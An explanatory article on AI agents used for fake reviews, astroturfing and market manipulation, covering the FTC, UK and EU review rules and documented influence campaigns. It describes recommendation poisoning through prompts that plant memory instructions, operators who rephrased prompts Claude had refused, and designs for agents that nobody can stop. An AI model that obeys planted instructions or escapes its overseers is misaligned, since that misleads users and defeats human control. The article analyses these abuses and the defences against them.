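# AI agents that manipulate reviews, public opinion and markets on someone's behalf

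## What it means for an agent to act for an initiator

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, acting through tools such as accounts, browsers or trading systems. People use agents to write software, answer email and do research. They can also use them to make products, politicians or investments look more popular than they are, or to wear down someone they dislike.

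*Algorithmic Entities* (2018), by the law professor Lynn LoPucki, discusses companies and other legal entities that a program controls without human participation, though lawyers dispute whether such companies are possible. LoPucki suggested that people might launch one for terrorism, to have some chosen impact on the world, or to benefit particular people or causes. The program could benefit the person who launched it directly, for example by paying them its surplus. It could also benefit them indirectly by promoting or consuming their products, harassing their opponents, manipulating securities prices, or posting positive or negative reviews on the internet.

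LoPucki did not spell these out, apart from a footnote suggesting that the entity might become a franchisee. A program that promotes a product could recommend it to strangers or sell it through a shop that looks independent. A program that harasses opponents might send a critic abuse every day, or publish accusations where the critic's employer will find them. A program that manipulates a share price could spread false news about the company or place orders that mislead other traders about demand, so that someone who already holds the share can sell at a better price. A restaurant gains from reviews that praise its own food and from reviews that complain about the place next door. In each case, the person behind the program benefits even if the program never pays them.

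LoPucki calls that person the initiator. Here the term means the person or body that launches an agent, sets its objective and stands to benefit.

### How a language model becomes an agent

In 2018, LoPucki thought that a simple program on a computer costing a few hundred dollars could run a vending-machine business, but only until circumstances changed, because the program could not adapt. LoPucki's example of a program that could adapt was IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. LoPucki estimated that a computer able to run a modified copy of Watson might cost $500,000 to $1 million. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, have since made adaptable programs affordable for hobbyists.

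A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open an account or post anything. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in an ordinary program that acts on its output. The programmer Simon Willison, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), describes the result as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

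Suppose a bakery owner wants an agent to find customers on a local forum. The owner writes the goal and some rules in plain English. The surrounding program sends this text to the model with a list of tools for searching the forum, opening a thread and posting a reply. The model returns a request to search for "birthday cake". The program runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends everything back to the model. The model then returns a request to open one of the threads and, once the program has sent it the contents, a request to post a reply. The owner doesn't choose the thread or write the reply. The exchange continues until the model returns a message that the job is done or the program reaches a limit the owner has set, such as a maximum number of rounds.

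*Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses that last feature to distinguish agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance and the model fills in the text at each step, whereas in an agent the model directs the steps itself. People use the word "agent" loosely for both, so propaganda described as "autonomous" may come from a workflow. One of the most heavily automated campaigns in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) was a workflow. A script had Claude produce fake Bengali news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts, and a second script queued the finished videos for YouTube.

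*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses similar criteria. It includes only products that can work with little oversight, break a broad goal into parts, change things in the outside world and handle vague instructions. In practice, the researchers looked for at least three tool uses in pursuit of a goal without step-by-step direction. Thirty widely used products met these and the index's other criteria at the end of 2025.

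An agent also needs memory. Within one session the growing text serves as short-term memory, but a new session starts without it. Developers get around this by storing information in files. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, keeps one file for operating instructions, another for the agent's persona and tone, and a third for long-term memory. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* documentation, the program gives the model the contents of these files at the start of each session. The agent can also edit them. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a research group at Northeastern University, OpenClaw also wakes the agent about every half hour so it can check messages or resume unfinished work when nobody is talking to it.

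An agent that posts in public can also use these files to store a persona, meaning an invented identity with a name, a history and a style. This lets the agent keep the persona consistent across posts for as long as the files last.

### Who can still stop it

By LoPucki's definition, the initiator sets the program's objectives before launch and afterwards neither owns nor controls the entity. LoPucki also required that the human who created the program no longer be able to modify it. An agent is released if its initiator can no longer control it after launch, and supervised if the initiator, or someone acting for the initiator, can still redirect or stop it.

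The campaigns that investigators have documented so far mostly involved supervised agents, or people using a model as a writing tool. Anthropic described nine influence operations in September 2026, all of them run by people. One, which Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement, came closest to having an agent do the work. Its staff shared an agent that had long-term memory files and could keep producing material without a person directing each session. Even so, correctors passed drafts up to managers, and a committee approved the output. The Bangladeshi operation needed far less attention, but one person had built it and kept it supplied with accounts, 29 in all.

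More autonomous campaigns have since come to light. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times article, reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had released hundreds of agents, which opened fake accounts and filled them with false posts. US officials and security researchers told the newspaper that this took minimal human interaction. People still operated these systems, however, and in most cases had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing such work.

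A supervisor in this sense has power over the agent but may hardly use it. In early 2026, an anonymous operator set up an OpenClaw agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent then published an attack on a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib who had rejected its code. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer's own account, quotes the operator as describing scheduled tasks that the agent managed for itself and "five to ten word replies with min supervision". Nobody can verify that description, but the operator could have stopped the agent at any time and left it running for six days after the attack. OpenClaw makes it easy to stop an agent. A new message can redirect a task already under way, and another setting aborts the task.

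The initiator is often not the person who operates the agent. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts whose users probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. In such an arrangement, the initiator is the government, which wants the result and pays for it, while the company launches and steers the agent. The agent still counts as supervised because the company acts for the government, though the government may not know how the company does the work.

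Papers differ on whether released agents exist yet. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) states that agents which no human can stop are already running, citing an experiment called Spore.fun. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls agents that pay for their own upkeep without human involvement a "near-term possibility". *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) sets out how an initiator could make a released agent. In its design, the agent runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip, and generates its own cryptographic keys there. Nobody else, including the person who deployed it, can extract the keys, inspect the agent or sign in its place. The agent buys computing power by contract from decentralised networks.

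Companies often advertise an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet as autonomous, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that a wallet only lets the agent make payments without asking, and that operators may still shut down the model or the servers it depends on. This argument refutes most of the advertising, but it is weaker against agents on sealed hardware in a network that no single operator runs.

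None of the nine operations Anthropic identified involved a released agent. This is weak evidence about the rest of the world, because Anthropic sees only how people use its own models and would not notice an agent running elsewhere on a freely downloadable model.

### Bots, sock puppets and sellers of followers

People faked popularity long before language models existed. The cheapest method was the scripted social bot, an account that follows rules its programmer wrote beforehand, such as following certain users, reposting anything with a given hashtag, or publishing a sentence from a list. These bots can inflate follower and repost counts, but they are bad at conversation.

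In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2019), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the American company Devumi had filled more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers and made over 32,000 sales of fake YouTube views. Its customers included actors and athletes, as well as law firm partners and investment professionals who wanted to impress clients. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Social Media Bot Company Devumi LLC Reaches $2.5 Million Settlement with FTC* (2019), cited reporting that Devumi held at least 3.5 million automated accounts, thousands of which used the personal details of real people. The FTC obtained a $2.5 million judgment against Devumi's owner and agreed that once he had paid $250,000, it would suspend the rest.

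When a campaign needed written text, people had to write it. A sock puppet is an account falsely presented as independent of the person who runs it. On the day it announced the Devumi settlement, the FTC announced another with the cosmetics firm Sunday Riley, whose managers had allegedly used false identities to review their own products on the retailer Sephora's website. The chief executive had told staff to create three accounts each and always leave five stars. Organising support in this way while making it look spontaneous and hiding the sponsor is called astroturfing, after a brand of artificial grass. It takes more staff time as the number of apparent supporters grows.

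An agent can write posts for closer to the price of a bot. It can phrase the same message differently every time, so that a hundred posts don't look like copies. It can also keep many personas distinct. Candid.Technology reported on an earlier Anthropic case in which a company selling influence campaigns used Claude to decide when each fake account should comment, like or share. The system kept a record of each persona's attributes and past activity. The accounts had instructions to answer with humour or sarcasm when someone accused them of being bots, which a scripted bot could hardly do convincingly.

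The difference is greatest in conversation. In the Iranian exile operation, Anthropic found that the agent had processed about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic could tell, the contacts did not know they were talking to an agent.

Agents can also adapt when something fails, though this is the least documented of their advantages in influence campaigns. The clearest example in Anthropic's report comes from hacking, where a Russian espionage group used agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product recognised it. Researchers use the term "AI swarm" for many agents with lasting personas that coordinate and adapt in this way.

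In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but regards their effect on public opinion as an open question.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

The bakery owner's agent could recommend the cakes honestly by posting from an account in the bakery's name and saying that it is an automated assistant. That is advertising, and a political party could use the same software for open advocacy. If the agent instead posts as five delighted customers, the software and perhaps even the praise are the same, but readers are misled about where the praise comes from.

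A workable test is whether people are misled about who is speaking, how many are speaking, or what is true. Sunday Riley's staff hid who was speaking, and Devumi sold fake followers. The Bangladeshi operation invented its news, and its operator noted that "no one knows the news is fake".

Accurate content does not rescue a campaign that fails on the other counts. One Kenyan user had Claude write posts in batches of 50 praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comments by ordinary people. Even if every word about the electricity price was correct, a reader would have mistaken one person's work for a public mood. (The same user ran the same procedure for retail brands, so LoPucki's product promotion and political astroturfing can be one job with the names changed.)

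Anthropic defines influence operations by the intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence. The test here is the effect on the audience, so we can ask whether an agent manipulated people even when nobody meant it to. Neither approach depends on whether anyone was paid. The FTC's order allowed Sunday Riley to use endorsements from people connected to the company, as long as it disclosed any unexpected connection clearly and close to the endorsement.

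Agents that do not disclose that they are AI are a harder case. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index do not disclose this to users or third parties by default. If the bakery's official account answers a question and the customer imagines a human employee typing, the customer still knows that the answer comes from the bakery and is mistaken only about how it was produced. That seems a minor deception, if it is one at all. It becomes serious when the account passes for another member of the public, because readers then count the opinion of a person who does not exist.

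Three of LoPucki's four uses fit the test well. Fake reviews misrepresent who is speaking, covert promotion usually does too, and deceptive trading misrepresents how many people want to buy or sell. Harassment fits badly, because a thousand hostile messages from an agent that openly names its initiator would deceive nobody but could still drive the recipient offline.

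## Fake reviews and hidden promotion

Of LoPucki's four uses, posting reviews has the clearest legal definition. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, which took effect in October 2024, forbids a business to write, create or sell a consumer review that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience of it was. A business also breaks the rule if it buys such a review of its own products when it knew or should have known that the review was false.

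FTC staff read the rule on fake reviews as covering false claims about a reviewer's experience with a product, but not insincere opinions of it. For example, a review saying that a kettle has boiled water every morning for a year is fake if the reviewer never used the kettle, but a daily user can call it beautiful while privately finding it ugly without breaking the rule.

The FTC's rule on fake reviews does not mention AI. If a business has a language model write a review as a customer who does not exist, the review is fake, just as it would be if an employee had written it. FTC staff say companies may use AI-generated presenters in their marketing, but not to deliver fake testimonials.

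The rule defines a "review" as an evaluation on a website at least partly devoted to collecting such evaluations. The bakery agent's posts on a local forum, written as five delighted customers, would therefore probably count as testimonials instead, which are promotional messages that people are likely to take for a customer's own views. The same ban applies to testimonials. The rule also prohibits a business from presenting a review website it controls as independent. It would now cover Devumi's old trade too, because it bans selling or buying fake followers, views and likes, including those generated by bots, when the seller or buyer knew or should have known that they were fake and they misrepresent someone's influence for commercial purposes.

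The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template*, a letter for companies suspected of breaking its fake review rule, lists a maximum civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. If a court counted each review as a violation, 100 fake reviews could cost a business up to $5.3 million. Courts can impose these penalties only for knowing violations. Misled customers cannot sue under the rule, which also does not make ordinary consumers liable for what they post.

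The FTC was slow to use these powers. According to the National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), the agency sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. In April 2026 it announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement sold as helping children grow taller. The FTC alleged that the company offered customers incentives for five-star reviews, told employees to post fake ones, and created social media profiles to praise the product on the company's own pages. In May, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it advertised local repair businesses that did not exist and posted five-star reviews of them.

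### The UK and the EU

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025. It also bans paid reviews that are not clearly marked as paid, and bans businesses from hiding negative reviews or showing misleading star ratings. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide without going to court that a company has broken the law, and fine it up to 10% of its global turnover.

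The CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews* announced five investigations in March 2026. *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews*, by the law firm TLT, describes them as the first formal fake-review cases under the Act. The CMA is investigating whether the funeral company Dignity asked staff to praise its crematoria, and whether the food company Pasta Evangelists gave customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews. It is also examining whether Just Eat's system inflated star ratings, and whether one-star reviews moderated by Feefo went missing from Autotrader. None of these concerns is about AI-written text. All five cases were still open in October 2026, according to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), an update by the CMA's head of consumer protection. The seven cases the CMA had settled in the preceding six months concerned pricing.

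British regulators expect more of websites that carry reviews than US regulators do. Under the FTC's rule, a US retailer that merely hosts reviews is not liable for fake ones and does not have to look for them. Cochrane expects hosts to have effective systems for preventing misleading content and to act promptly when they find a problem.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans similar conduct. Since May 2022, its list of practices that are always unfair has included submitting false consumer reviews to promote a product, or commissioning someone else to do so. A trader also breaks the directive by claiming that reviews come from real customers without taking reasonable steps to check.

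### Hard cases

Suppose a hotel guest gives ChatGPT rough notes about a stay and posts the review it writes. The guest exists and stayed at the hotel, so the review is genuine as long as it sticks to the notes. If the model adds a breakfast that the guest never ate, the review misrepresents the guest's experience, though the guest is not liable under the FTC's rule. The hotel would take more of a risk by supplying the wording itself. FTC staff say that a business should not provide the text of a testimonial unless it has a reasonable basis for believing that the text matches the customer's experience.

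A paid review can be entirely truthful. In the US, a restaurant may give diners a voucher for a review, provided it neither says nor implies that the review must be positive. Offering the voucher only for five stars breaks the rule, even if the diner loved the meal and discloses the voucher. Nobody has written a fake review in that case, but the restaurant has still paid for a particular opinion. The UK ban turns on disclosure, so a voucher with no conditions attached is also a problem if readers aren't told about it. (In the US, hiding the voucher might breach the FTC Act, the older and broader law against deceptive practices.)

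The definition is least clear for an agent that has used a service itself. Suppose an agent rents server space for its initiator, runs jobs on it for a month and then posts a review. If it identifies itself as an AI agent and correctly reports that the servers failed twice, it has misled nobody. The FTC's rule may not apply, because it covers evaluations by a consumer or purported consumer and does not define "consumer". FTC staff say that AI-generated stock avatars do not give consumer reviews, which suggests that software is excluded, but they were discussing advertising, not agents that buy things. If the agent instead posts as Dave, an invented small-business owner, the review is fake even if it reports the failures accurately.

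A restaurant that writes a false one-star review of a neighboring restaurant breaks the rule, because the ban on writing fake reviews also covers reviews of other businesses. The ban on buying fake reviews covers only reviews of the buyer's own business, so a restaurant that pays someone else to write the attack would instead fall under the separate ban on paying for reviews with a particular sentiment. That ban covers negative reviews and applies to other businesses' products as well as the payer's own. Whoever sells the review would also be liable.

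### What a fake review costs and earns

Writing is a small part of the cost of a fake review, at least on Amazon. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the assistants identified roughly 1,500 of these sellers' products, and the researchers tracked the products' reviews and sales. In 2020 they found about 23 active groups on an average day, with around 16,000 members each, though some people probably belonged to several.

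A seller posts a picture of a product in an online group. A member buys it on Amazon, leaves a five-star review and gets a full refund through PayPal. Amazon labels the review a verified purchase because the member bought the product. Sellers offered an extra payment for only about 15% of products, and it averaged $6.24.

The seller gets part of the refund back, because Amazon treats the purchase as a normal sale and pays the seller the price minus its commission. What the seller loses is the cost of making the product, plus sales tax, the PayPal fee and Amazon's commission. If P is the price and m is the share of the price left after production costs, then one fake review costs

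P × (1 − m + tax + PayPal fee + commission)

and each additional sale to an ordinary customer earns

P × (m − commission).

Dividing the cost by the earnings gives the number of extra sales needed to pay for the review. The price cancels out, so the margin decides the answer. He and colleagues used a tax rate of 6.56%, a PayPal fee of 2.9% and a commission of 8%. They compared two products that both sell for $25, one of them cheaper to make because its quality is lower. With those rates, the sums come out as follows:

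| | Costs $15 to make | Costs $20 to make |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund to the reviewer, with tax and fee | $27.37 | $27.37 |
| Payment from Amazon to the seller | $23.00 | $23.00 |
| Full cost of one fake review | $19.37 | $24.37 |
| Profit on one ordinary sale | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Extra sales needed to break even | 2.4 | 8.1 |

The worse product needs less than a third as many extra sales. This calculation leaves out the risk of punishment, but it shows why fake reviews appeal to sellers of cheap goods with high margins.

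The median campaign lasted six days. At their peak, the average rating of new reviews rose from about 4.3 stars to 4.5, and the number of reviews posted each week nearly doubled. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. The rise in ratings mostly faded within two to four weeks, while the products' better position in Amazon's search results lasted at least two months after recruiting stopped.

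Those figures do not prove that the reviews caused the sales, because many sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020. They compared 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting around that time, and so got little benefit, with about 1,300 whose sellers had started at other times. Amazon ranks products by sales, with 1 as the best seller. After recruiting began, the rank number of the 74 products rose by about 22%, while that of the others fell by about 16%. The comparison group is small and its products were older, although the researchers reduced this problem by matching similar products. The result is still good evidence that bought reviews raise sales.

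The data fit badly with some economists' argument that fake reviews need not hurt shoppers. In their theory, fake reviews work like advertising and mostly good products buy them, because a good new product with no reviews can struggle to get its first customers, and a seller confident of repeat business has more reason to pay for attention. But only 17 of the 1,500 products were in their first week on Amazon when their sellers began recruiting. If these had been good products in need of a start, their ratings should have held up after the campaigns ended. Instead, sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose. For products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star two months after it stopped.

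### Which steps an agent makes cheaper

AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports that Singapore's competition and consumer watchdog found one man had sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses, including hair studios, funeral companies and restaurants. Generative AI wrote the reviews, varying the style and adding local details. An online dashboard generated new reviews from a client's genuine four- and five-star Google reviews. Clients could edit the text and track their orders, and packages cost 139 to 219 Singapore dollars. The man still recruited people on Telegram and paid them to post the reviews.

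He admitted to generating the reviews and to recruiting and paying the reviewers, and 45 businesses admitted to buying from him. The businesses must remove the fake reviews and publish an apology for six months, including at their premises.

This was closer to a workflow than an agent, because a person ran the business and clients could approve each text. An agent could do more of the administration, such as messaging potential reviewers, checking which reviews had disappeared and writing replacements. The Singapore operation promised to replace removed reviews, up to 30% of an order. An agent could also write for many clients at once, as the Kenyan user from the previous section did with posts for retail brands.

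How much this saves depends on where the review appears. On Amazon, the refund pays for a real purchase and the use of a real person's account, and an agent needs both, as a human seller does. In the example above, getting the text for free would take almost nothing off the $19.37. An agent with access to a payment card could place the order itself, but someone would still have to pay for the goods. On a website that accepts reviews from people who haven't bought anything, the main obstacle is getting trusted accounts, and cheap writing matters more.

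The same difference affects attacks on competitors. He and colleagues expected few fake negative reviews on Amazon, because the attacker has to pay full price for the rival's product and gets none of the money back. The attacker also shares the benefit with every other seller that the rival's lost customers might choose. Where reviewers don't have to buy anything, the attacker avoids the cost of the product. If there are only two restaurants on a street, the attacker also gets most of the benefit.

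### Whether anyone can tell

Readers cannot reliably tell AI-written fake reviews from real ones. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 288 people in the UK judged whether each of 50 reviews was real or fake. Half were real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. ChatGPT o1 wrote the other half from product descriptions, with instructions to imitate the habits of real reviewers. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 66% of the real reviews but only 36% of the fakes. Participants who were more confident or more familiar with language models did no better than the others.

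The researchers then gave the same reviews to seven language models, three times each. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 50%. Grok-3 reached 50% by calling every review real. ChatGPT o1, which had written the fakes, identified its own work once in 75 attempts.

Human participants distrusted praise, so they caught fake reviews more often when the rating was high, but they also rejected many genuine five-star reviews. They were more likely to miss fake complaints, which helps anyone attacking a competitor. The models classified almost every review as genuine and missed longer fakes more often.

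These results come from only 25 fakes, all written by one model with carefully designed instructions, so a less careful campaign might be easier to spot. But the models tested are nearly two years old, and there is little reason to think that newer ones write less convincingly. The result for software covers only general-purpose chatbots that had not been trained to classify such text. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a purpose-trained detector did well, though other studies found that detectors can fail on text from an unfamiliar model. Review websites can also check accounts, purchases and timing, which the chatbots did not have.

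Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems need trustworthy proof of purchase. This would prevent people from posting reviews without buying the product, but it would not stop the sellers in the Facebook groups, whose reviewers do buy it. Of the reviews that Amazon later deleted from the products He and colleagues tracked, 98% had the verified-purchase label.

### Why removals do not measure how many exist

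Amazon, Google, Trustpilot and Tripadvisor publish how many fake reviews they block or remove. A large total could mean that a website has many fakes, that it is good at finding them, or that it removes many genuine reviews by mistake. A fall in the total could mean that fraud has declined or that fakes have become harder to detect.

The number of reviews Amazon removes is an unreliable measure of fraud. Removals jumped with its mass deletion in March 2020 because Amazon had changed its approach, while sellers kept recruiting reviewers as before. Anyone using removals to measure fraud would have wrongly concluded that fake reviews had surged.

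Removals can also come too late. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the products that He and colleagues tracked. The deletions seemed well targeted, since the deleted reviews had higher ratings and more photos than the ones that stayed. But half of them had been up for at least 53 days, and the average was over 100 days. By then, most campaigns had finished and the sellers had made their extra sales. In a removal total, a review that misled shoppers for three months counts the same as one blocked before anybody read it. If the review seller replaces each deleted review, as the Singapore operator offered to, one order can also add to the total several times.

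Direct estimates of how many reviews are fake vary too widely to give a reliable figure. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 study for the UK government that estimated that at least one in ten reviews on third-party shopping websites are fake. The CMA quotes research by the company Truth Engine suggesting that up to half of all online reviews are fake. The government study counted human-written and AI-written fakes together, so it doesn't show how many were written by AI.

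### Promotion aimed at AI assistants

Many people now ask an AI assistant what to buy instead of reading reviews, so a company can try to influence the assistant by putting favourable material on the web. An assistant comparing kettles may read reviews and articles before it answers, and fake ones can sway it. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, the models identified only 9% of fake reviews, which suggests that an assistant would rarely reject one because of how it is written. A web page, document or email can also contain hidden instructions that the assistant may follow as though they came from the user.

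Microsoft (2026) described a version of this that targets the assistant's memory and called it AI recommendation poisoning. Some company websites have a button for summarising the page with AI. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant saves this instruction, it may treat it as the user's own preference. A user who asks weeks later which accounting software to buy has no reason to connect the answer with the button.

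Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some requests put whole passages of advertising copy into the assistant's memory. Free tools make the buttons easy to add, and their makers advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting a website to appear higher in search results).

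This is good evidence that companies are trying the technique, but not that it increases sales. Microsoft did not measure whether users received different recommendations or bought different products. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported methods no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft sells products that protect against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in presenting them as dangerous, but its count of attempts does not depend on how dangerous they are.

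Developers can filter known attacks and train or design assistants to treat outside text differently from a user's instructions. Users can open the assistant's settings and delete memories they don't recognise, which is easier than spotting a fake review because the planted sentence appears in the list.

The practice is manipulation by the test in the previous section, because the user mistakes a company's advertisement for the assistant's independent advice. The FTC's review rule fits it poorly, because an assistant is not a consumer and the company that plants the instruction does not control the assistant as it would control a fake review website. Broader laws against misleading customers fit better. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK in November 2026, the CMA (2026) said that consumer law applies to such agents as it does to any other product, and that businesses must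 not mislead people or leave out key information.

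## Faked public support and how agents produce it

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the general term for using accounts together while misleading people about who runs them or whether they are connected. One example is a person who runs twenty accounts posing as residents in favour of a new shopping centre. Another is twenty of the developer's employees posing as unconnected neighbours, even though all twenty are real people. The term applies even if the posts are accurate and nobody uses AI.

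AI swarms are a newer way to fake public support. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious swarm by five features. Its agents keep lasting identities and memories, and they pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content. They also adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. Older campaigns repeat one message from many accounts on a rigid schedule until a platform's ranking system treats it as popular. A swarm could make a message seem just as popular with posts that look unrelated, from accounts that have belonged to a community for months.

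Parts of this description are a forecast. For example, Schroeder and colleagues expect that swarms may run millions of small experiments on wording and spread the versions that work, but they don't cite a campaign that has done so. Most documented campaigns used invented identities and had a shared objective, but people scheduled and corrected the work. The agents that the New York Times reported in Iran, China and Israel probably come closest to the definition, because they needed very little human help to open accounts and fill them with content.

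Real movements also coordinate their posts. A tenants' union might send 500 members the same paragraph about rent and ask them all to post it at six on Monday. Near-identical posts would then appear within minutes, much as they would from a fake network. But the 500 tenants exist, each chose to post, and the union doesn't hide its part, so a reader who concludes that 500 people want lower rents is right.

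It makes little difference whether a language model wrote the union's paragraph. Schroeder and colleagues accept that AI tools could help people take part in politics when they lack time or struggle with the language, as long as the tools are disclosed and impersonate nobody. Payment is a bigger problem. Anthropic says that Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers to push a message, and readers who don't know about the money will mistake the influencers for volunteers.

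### The steps of a campaign

Suppose the shopping centre's developer hires a company to convince the city council that residents want the centre. The company needs an objective, such as persuading three undecided councillors that their own voters support it. In the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2026, people set the objectives. One operator, whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, wrote his objective into a file that Claude received in hundreds of sessions. The file called for an operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide.

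The company then studies its audience. An agent could read local forums and sort residents by their worries, such as parking, jobs or rents. Software already does much of this work. The Iranian exile operation from the first section collected material from over 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation and politics.

The next step is to create personas, such as a retired bus driver who misses the old market or a student looking for weekend work. A model can write their biographies in seconds, but accounts for them are harder to get. People have usually had to supply the accounts, although the Times's reporting suggests that this is changing.

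People have handed over writing the posts more completely than any other step, but they still tend to choose the topics and check the results. A Russian operator who wrote articles about African politics with ChatGPT sometimes pasted in detailed edits from a manager. Russian operators in the Central African Republic reversed the usual arrangement and used Claude to manage people. Claude drafted employment contracts for a radio station and the criteria for scoring its staff's articles. The operators scored the articles themselves, then asked Claude whom to keep and whom to dismiss.

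A person or a script must then post the material. The Bangladeshi operator had a script for this. The Kenyan operator had Claude put batches of posts on a page with a button that copied them all, which suggests a person pasted them by hand. Other accounts then like, share and reply to the posts so that the platform shows them to strangers. The developer's company could also buy advertisements, as a Chinese contractor planned to do on Facebook.

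Finally, the company counts views and replies, reports to its client and changes what isn't working. In October 2025, for example, accounts in a Chinese operation against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi used a hashtag that meant "right-wing symbiont" in awkward Japanese. By November they were using a more idiomatic version. It is unclear whether a person or a model noticed the mistake. If an agent measured its results and revised its posts itself, people would only need to set the objective and provide resources, but there is little evidence of campaigns that worked this way from start to finish.

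### Three commercial operations

Anthropic traced the largest commercial network it found to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The network consisted of about 70 fake news websites, an X account for each, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on their stories. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of journalists who did not exist.

Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and made others by rewriting real journalism. The operators wanted the sites to rank well in search engines, so in every prompt they required the same format, with exact length limits and three or four links to other articles on the site. They sometimes turned one story into versions with opposite political slants for different audiences, or added a political angle to a story that had none. This was more a workflow than an agent, because the operators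 had fixed the steps beforehand.

The websites looked independent, but the operators had registered them from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran them all from one system. On 11 September 2025, several of them published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

Anthropic concludes that the network changed its politics to suit whoever was paying. It cites the lack of a consistent ideology and signs that someone with a stake in the Congolese conflict was a customer, but it could not identify any customer. It also describes a heavy focus on Congo, with articles that usually backed the government, yet only 318 of the 8,913 articles (less than 4%) were about Congo. The rest may have been work for other clients, or filler to make the sites look like real newspapers. An advertising agency might also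 publish slanted news on every side just to attract visitors. The sites and their commenters deceived readers in every case, but the evidence for paying political clients is weaker than the evidence for the network itself.

The second operation sold a tool instead of articles. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, offered clients a platform for manipulating elections, mainly in Malaysia. The company presented the product as a defence against disinformation, but in its own documents it advertised a "military-grade" system for political operations. An operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build the dashboards that ran the platform.

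The platform combined census and electoral data with millions of voter records to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, concentrating on race, religion and royalty. It managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X and tried to make each look like an ordinary user's before using it. Clients could set the number of artificial views for a politician's posts. Anthropic saw a request for a million views in support of the prime minister, though this does not show that he or his staff knew about it. The platform's dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for another senior official, but nobody outside the company has confirmed those figures, and the company has a reason to inflate them because it sells this engagement.

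The platform also had a news website, Malaysia Pulse, which took real Malaysian reporting, had a model rewrite it several times and published it under invented names. The site republished articles from Russian and Chinese state media after removing any sign of where they came from. The platform also produced false dossiers on opponents. When Claude refused a request, the operator reworded it in milder terms and kept building. The company sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

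The Kenyan operation was much simpler. One person, using the marketing name Elkins Marketer, chose the topic, message and hashtags before Claude wrote the posts. Besides the posts about electricity prices, the operator produced batches claiming that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator used the same template word for word for retail brands. Claude rewrote a promotional message as a series of casual remarks, with a link in every fifth post.

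Anthropic did not establish whether a politician or party had ordered the political posts. Unlike the Malaysian platform, the operation needed no voter data or custom software.

### How OpenAI's cases compare

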